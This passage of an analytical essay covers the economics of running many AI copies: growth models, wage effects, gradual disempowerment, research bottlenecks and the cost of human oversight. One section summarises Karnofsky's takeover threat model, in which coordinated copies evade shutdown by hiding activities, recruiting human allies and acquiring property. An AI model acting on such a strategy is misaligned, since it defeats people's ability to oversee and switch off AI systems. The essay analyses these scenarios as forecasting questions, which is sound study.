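Copies also have an advantage in learning. If a new accounting system takes 100 hours to learn, a million people need 100 million hours. One AI copy could learn it and share what it learned with the others, as notes or as a change to the weights. *Superintelligence 5* lists duplication and shared memories among the advantages of digital minds.

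Having many copies also makes it harder to define a ceiling on quality. Suppose an expert makes a certain kind of discovery about once in 1,000 years of work. The million copies would make about 44,000 such discoveries a year if their attempts were independent and someone could recognize the successes. A proof that limits the quality of a typical attempt would therefore not limit the quality of the best one.

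### Earnings that buy more copies

If the owner of the copies in this example sold their work at $4 per expert-hour, each year's revenue would pay for twice as many copies the next year. At that rate there would be a billion copies after ten years, able to do far more work than everyone of working age. Long before then, the price would presumably fall as buyers ran out of work to order, or chips would become scarce. But this growth would not require any copy to become more intelligent.

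The standard growth models treat AI workers in much the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let the number of workers L, human and digital, change at the rate

dL/dt = s·f·Y/c − δL.

Y is the economy's output, s is the share of output that people invest, f is the share of investment that goes into AI, c is the cost of creating a digital worker, and δ is the rate at which workers drop out, for example because chips wear out. Labor normally grows only as fast as the population, but here it grows with output, and more labor produces more output.

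With technology held constant and δ treated as negligible, they find that the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

The AI workers only have to be as productive as the average American worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. At that value, the required investment rate would be about 20%.

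That cost looks too low, even on their own assumptions. They assume a chip that could run 1.6 such workers and costs $60,000 over three years, including electricity, which comes to $37,500 per worker. The required investment rate is then about 38%, or higher if chips wear out in three years. But they also expect hardware prices to halve every 2.5 years, which would bring the cost per worker down to $15,000 in a little over three years. The uncertainty about the brain matters more. They consider explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume.

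Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare this loop with the one in which AI improves AI. They conclude that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not. If they are right, a proof that self-improvement is limited would not rule out the more dependable source of rapid growth.

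In the simplest case, machines can do everything people do. Output is then AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is human labor, and A and B are their productivities. Even if A never rises, output grows exponentially as machines build more machines. If land and other natural resources are in fixed supply and earn 5% of income, growth depends on better technology, but it settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times without automation. Technology that improves by 1% a year would then give annual growth of 20% instead of about 1.5%.

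An earlier model, in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives a similar result. It assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that machines eventually become cheap enough to replace human labor. Annual growth then rises from 4.3% to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Later models combine the two loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also includes the cost of adjusting to rapid change, and users can vary its assumptions to see how much the outcome depends on them.

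### Outnumbered by equals

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them. He imagines a system that can do any job a person can do remotely. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the system could run many copies of it. Using estimates for a system built around 2036, he calculates that they could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

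The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each copy has to think ten times as long to do human-level work, several hundred million copies shrink to several tens of millions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-level workers. But even tens of millions of skilled workers who never sleep would be a very large workforce.

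Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies cooperate against humanity, and he leaves why they would to other essays. He therefore concludes only that they could win if they did cooperate. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the systems could recruit human allies, hide their activities or acquire property of their own. He acknowledges that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for them, but how much harder is a matter of judgment, because he offers illustrative scenarios and no measurements.

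People could lose influence without such conflict. In Hanson's model, once machines do most jobs, wages fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a salary of $100,000 falls to about $3,100 in ten years. People who own a fixed share of the machines still become richer, because total output rises rapidly, so how each person fares depends mainly on what they own. Trammell and Korinek are less certain that wages would fall, because wages can rise along with output if machines are imperfect substitutes for people.

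*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to politics and culture. It assumes only that machines become more competitive than people in most roles, not that their abilities jump suddenly or that AI systems cooperate with one another. Companies that insist on close human supervision would then lose business to those that don't. Students would have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which would make AI still more necessary.

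According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people fairly well partly because institutions need people. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and it would have less reason if it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead.

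In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy. If human income grew by 2% a year in an economy growing by 20%, people would be almost 50% richer after 20 years, but their share of income would have fallen from 60% to about 2%. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities.

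Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This is plausible, but they don't show that it would always defeat redistribution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A quality ceiling would break that assumption in one respect, but falling costs and wider use would still be enough for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, provided the ceiling is at or above the level of the people AI replaces.

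### The tasks left over

The bottlenecks that can hold back AI research can also hold back the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as depending on many tasks, called weak links, that can't easily replace one another.

Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model to American data from the past 70 years. If automation continues as it has in the economy as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite in the model, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary. Its record of which tasks people automated when comes from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

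Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that tasks complement one another, but calculate a much larger effect. They suppose that machines supply nearly unlimited labor for 90% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 10%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula used earlier for the limit on AI research gives a 100-fold rise in output. If AI supplied only nine times the existing amount of labor, output could rise at most tenfold.

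Much of the disagreement therefore concerns the speed of automation. A 100-fold rise means growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but less than 5% a year if it takes a century. Weak links make it harder to speed up growth, but they don't prevent a very large change in what people do for a living.

Human checking may be the last bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, limits the rest. In the two-dollar example, if a person paid $100 an hour spends three minutes checking each expert-hour of AI work, the check adds $5 and raises the total price from $2 to $7. The million copies would also need about 2.2 million full-time reviewers. The work would still cost only a fourteenth of the human price, but most of that cost would be human labor, so making the AI cheaper would barely reduce it.

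This pressures companies to check less. Whether that is safe depends on the task, because an undetected error in an advertisement does less harm than one in a bridge.

### Copies that repeat each other's work

Extra copies of an AI system help much more with ordinary production than with research. A second team of accountants can prepare a second set of tax returns, but a second research team that rediscovers the first team's algorithm adds almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that the standard growth models leave out this limit. They include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still allow technology to advance at any speed given enough researchers.

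In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one change before they know what to try next. Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The earlier example's figure of 44,000 discoveries a year depends on the attempts being independent, so the true number could be far smaller.

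But copies have some advantages over people as colleagues. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, progress depends on how fast better tools raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, it has no effect on an explosion. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer or doesn't happen. He notes that hardly anyone has measured how fast it rises.

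His objection applies more to the explosion in technology than to the replacement of workers, because an owner who wants a million contracts reviewed doesn't need the copies to have different ideas.

### From test scores to work without help

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of how close real systems are to the hypothetical expert. It compared AI models with professionals who averaged 14 years of experience, on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. In October 2025, the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their finished work and improving at a roughly steady rate. The OpenAI paper also examined whether models under human oversight could do the tasks more cheaply and quickly than unaided experts.

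The time saved depends on how often the AI's drafts are usable. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking an AI draft takes one, and the expert does the whole task by hand whenever the draft is bad. If half the drafts are good, the average time is 4.5 hours, a saving of about a third. If 90% are good, the average falls to 1.7 hours. It can't fall below one hour unless the expert stops checking, so even perfect drafts make the expert only seven times as fast.

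AI models can be widely used while doing little work independently. Naam cites a 2026 chart from Anthropic in which models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but complete none of them autonomously. Other employers may adopt AI more slowly, since AI companies have unusually good access to models and staff who know how to use them. A high rate of use also doesn't show how many workers the models could replace.

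AI use is also hard to measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes employees who use AI to produce more and hide it from their managers. Surveys of companies could therefore miss some of this use.

Laws may slow adoption further, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules could hold back growth for several decades, because the gains from evading them would be so large. They point to Britain's bans on exporting industrial machines and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smuggling defeated and the government had given up by the 1840s. But smuggling a machine is easier than openly running an unlicensed hospital, so the example is better evidence that laws would fail to stop the technology from spreading than that they would fail to restrict its uses.

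### Forecasting with a ceiling in place

A proof of a quality ceiling would rule out systems that outwit every expert through better ideas, and therefore many accounts of how an AI system might suddenly take control. We could infer much less from it about jobs, wages and political power, which depend on what an acceptable piece of work costs, how many tasks still need people, and how fast employers change how they operate.

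Some people already forecast the replacement of workers separately from superintelligence. On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues against a fast takeoff but allows that AI could still directly replace most remote workers. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. A forecaster who accepted a quality ceiling would have to lower that figure to the extent that it depended on superhuman ability, but their calculation about digital workers would not change, because it assumes only workers of average ability.

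The ceiling could also limit AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. Better medicine requires success at every step from the laboratory to the patient, whereas an attacker may need only one way into a bank's computers. A million AI systems, none better at hacking than the best human, could search for it at the same time without tiring.
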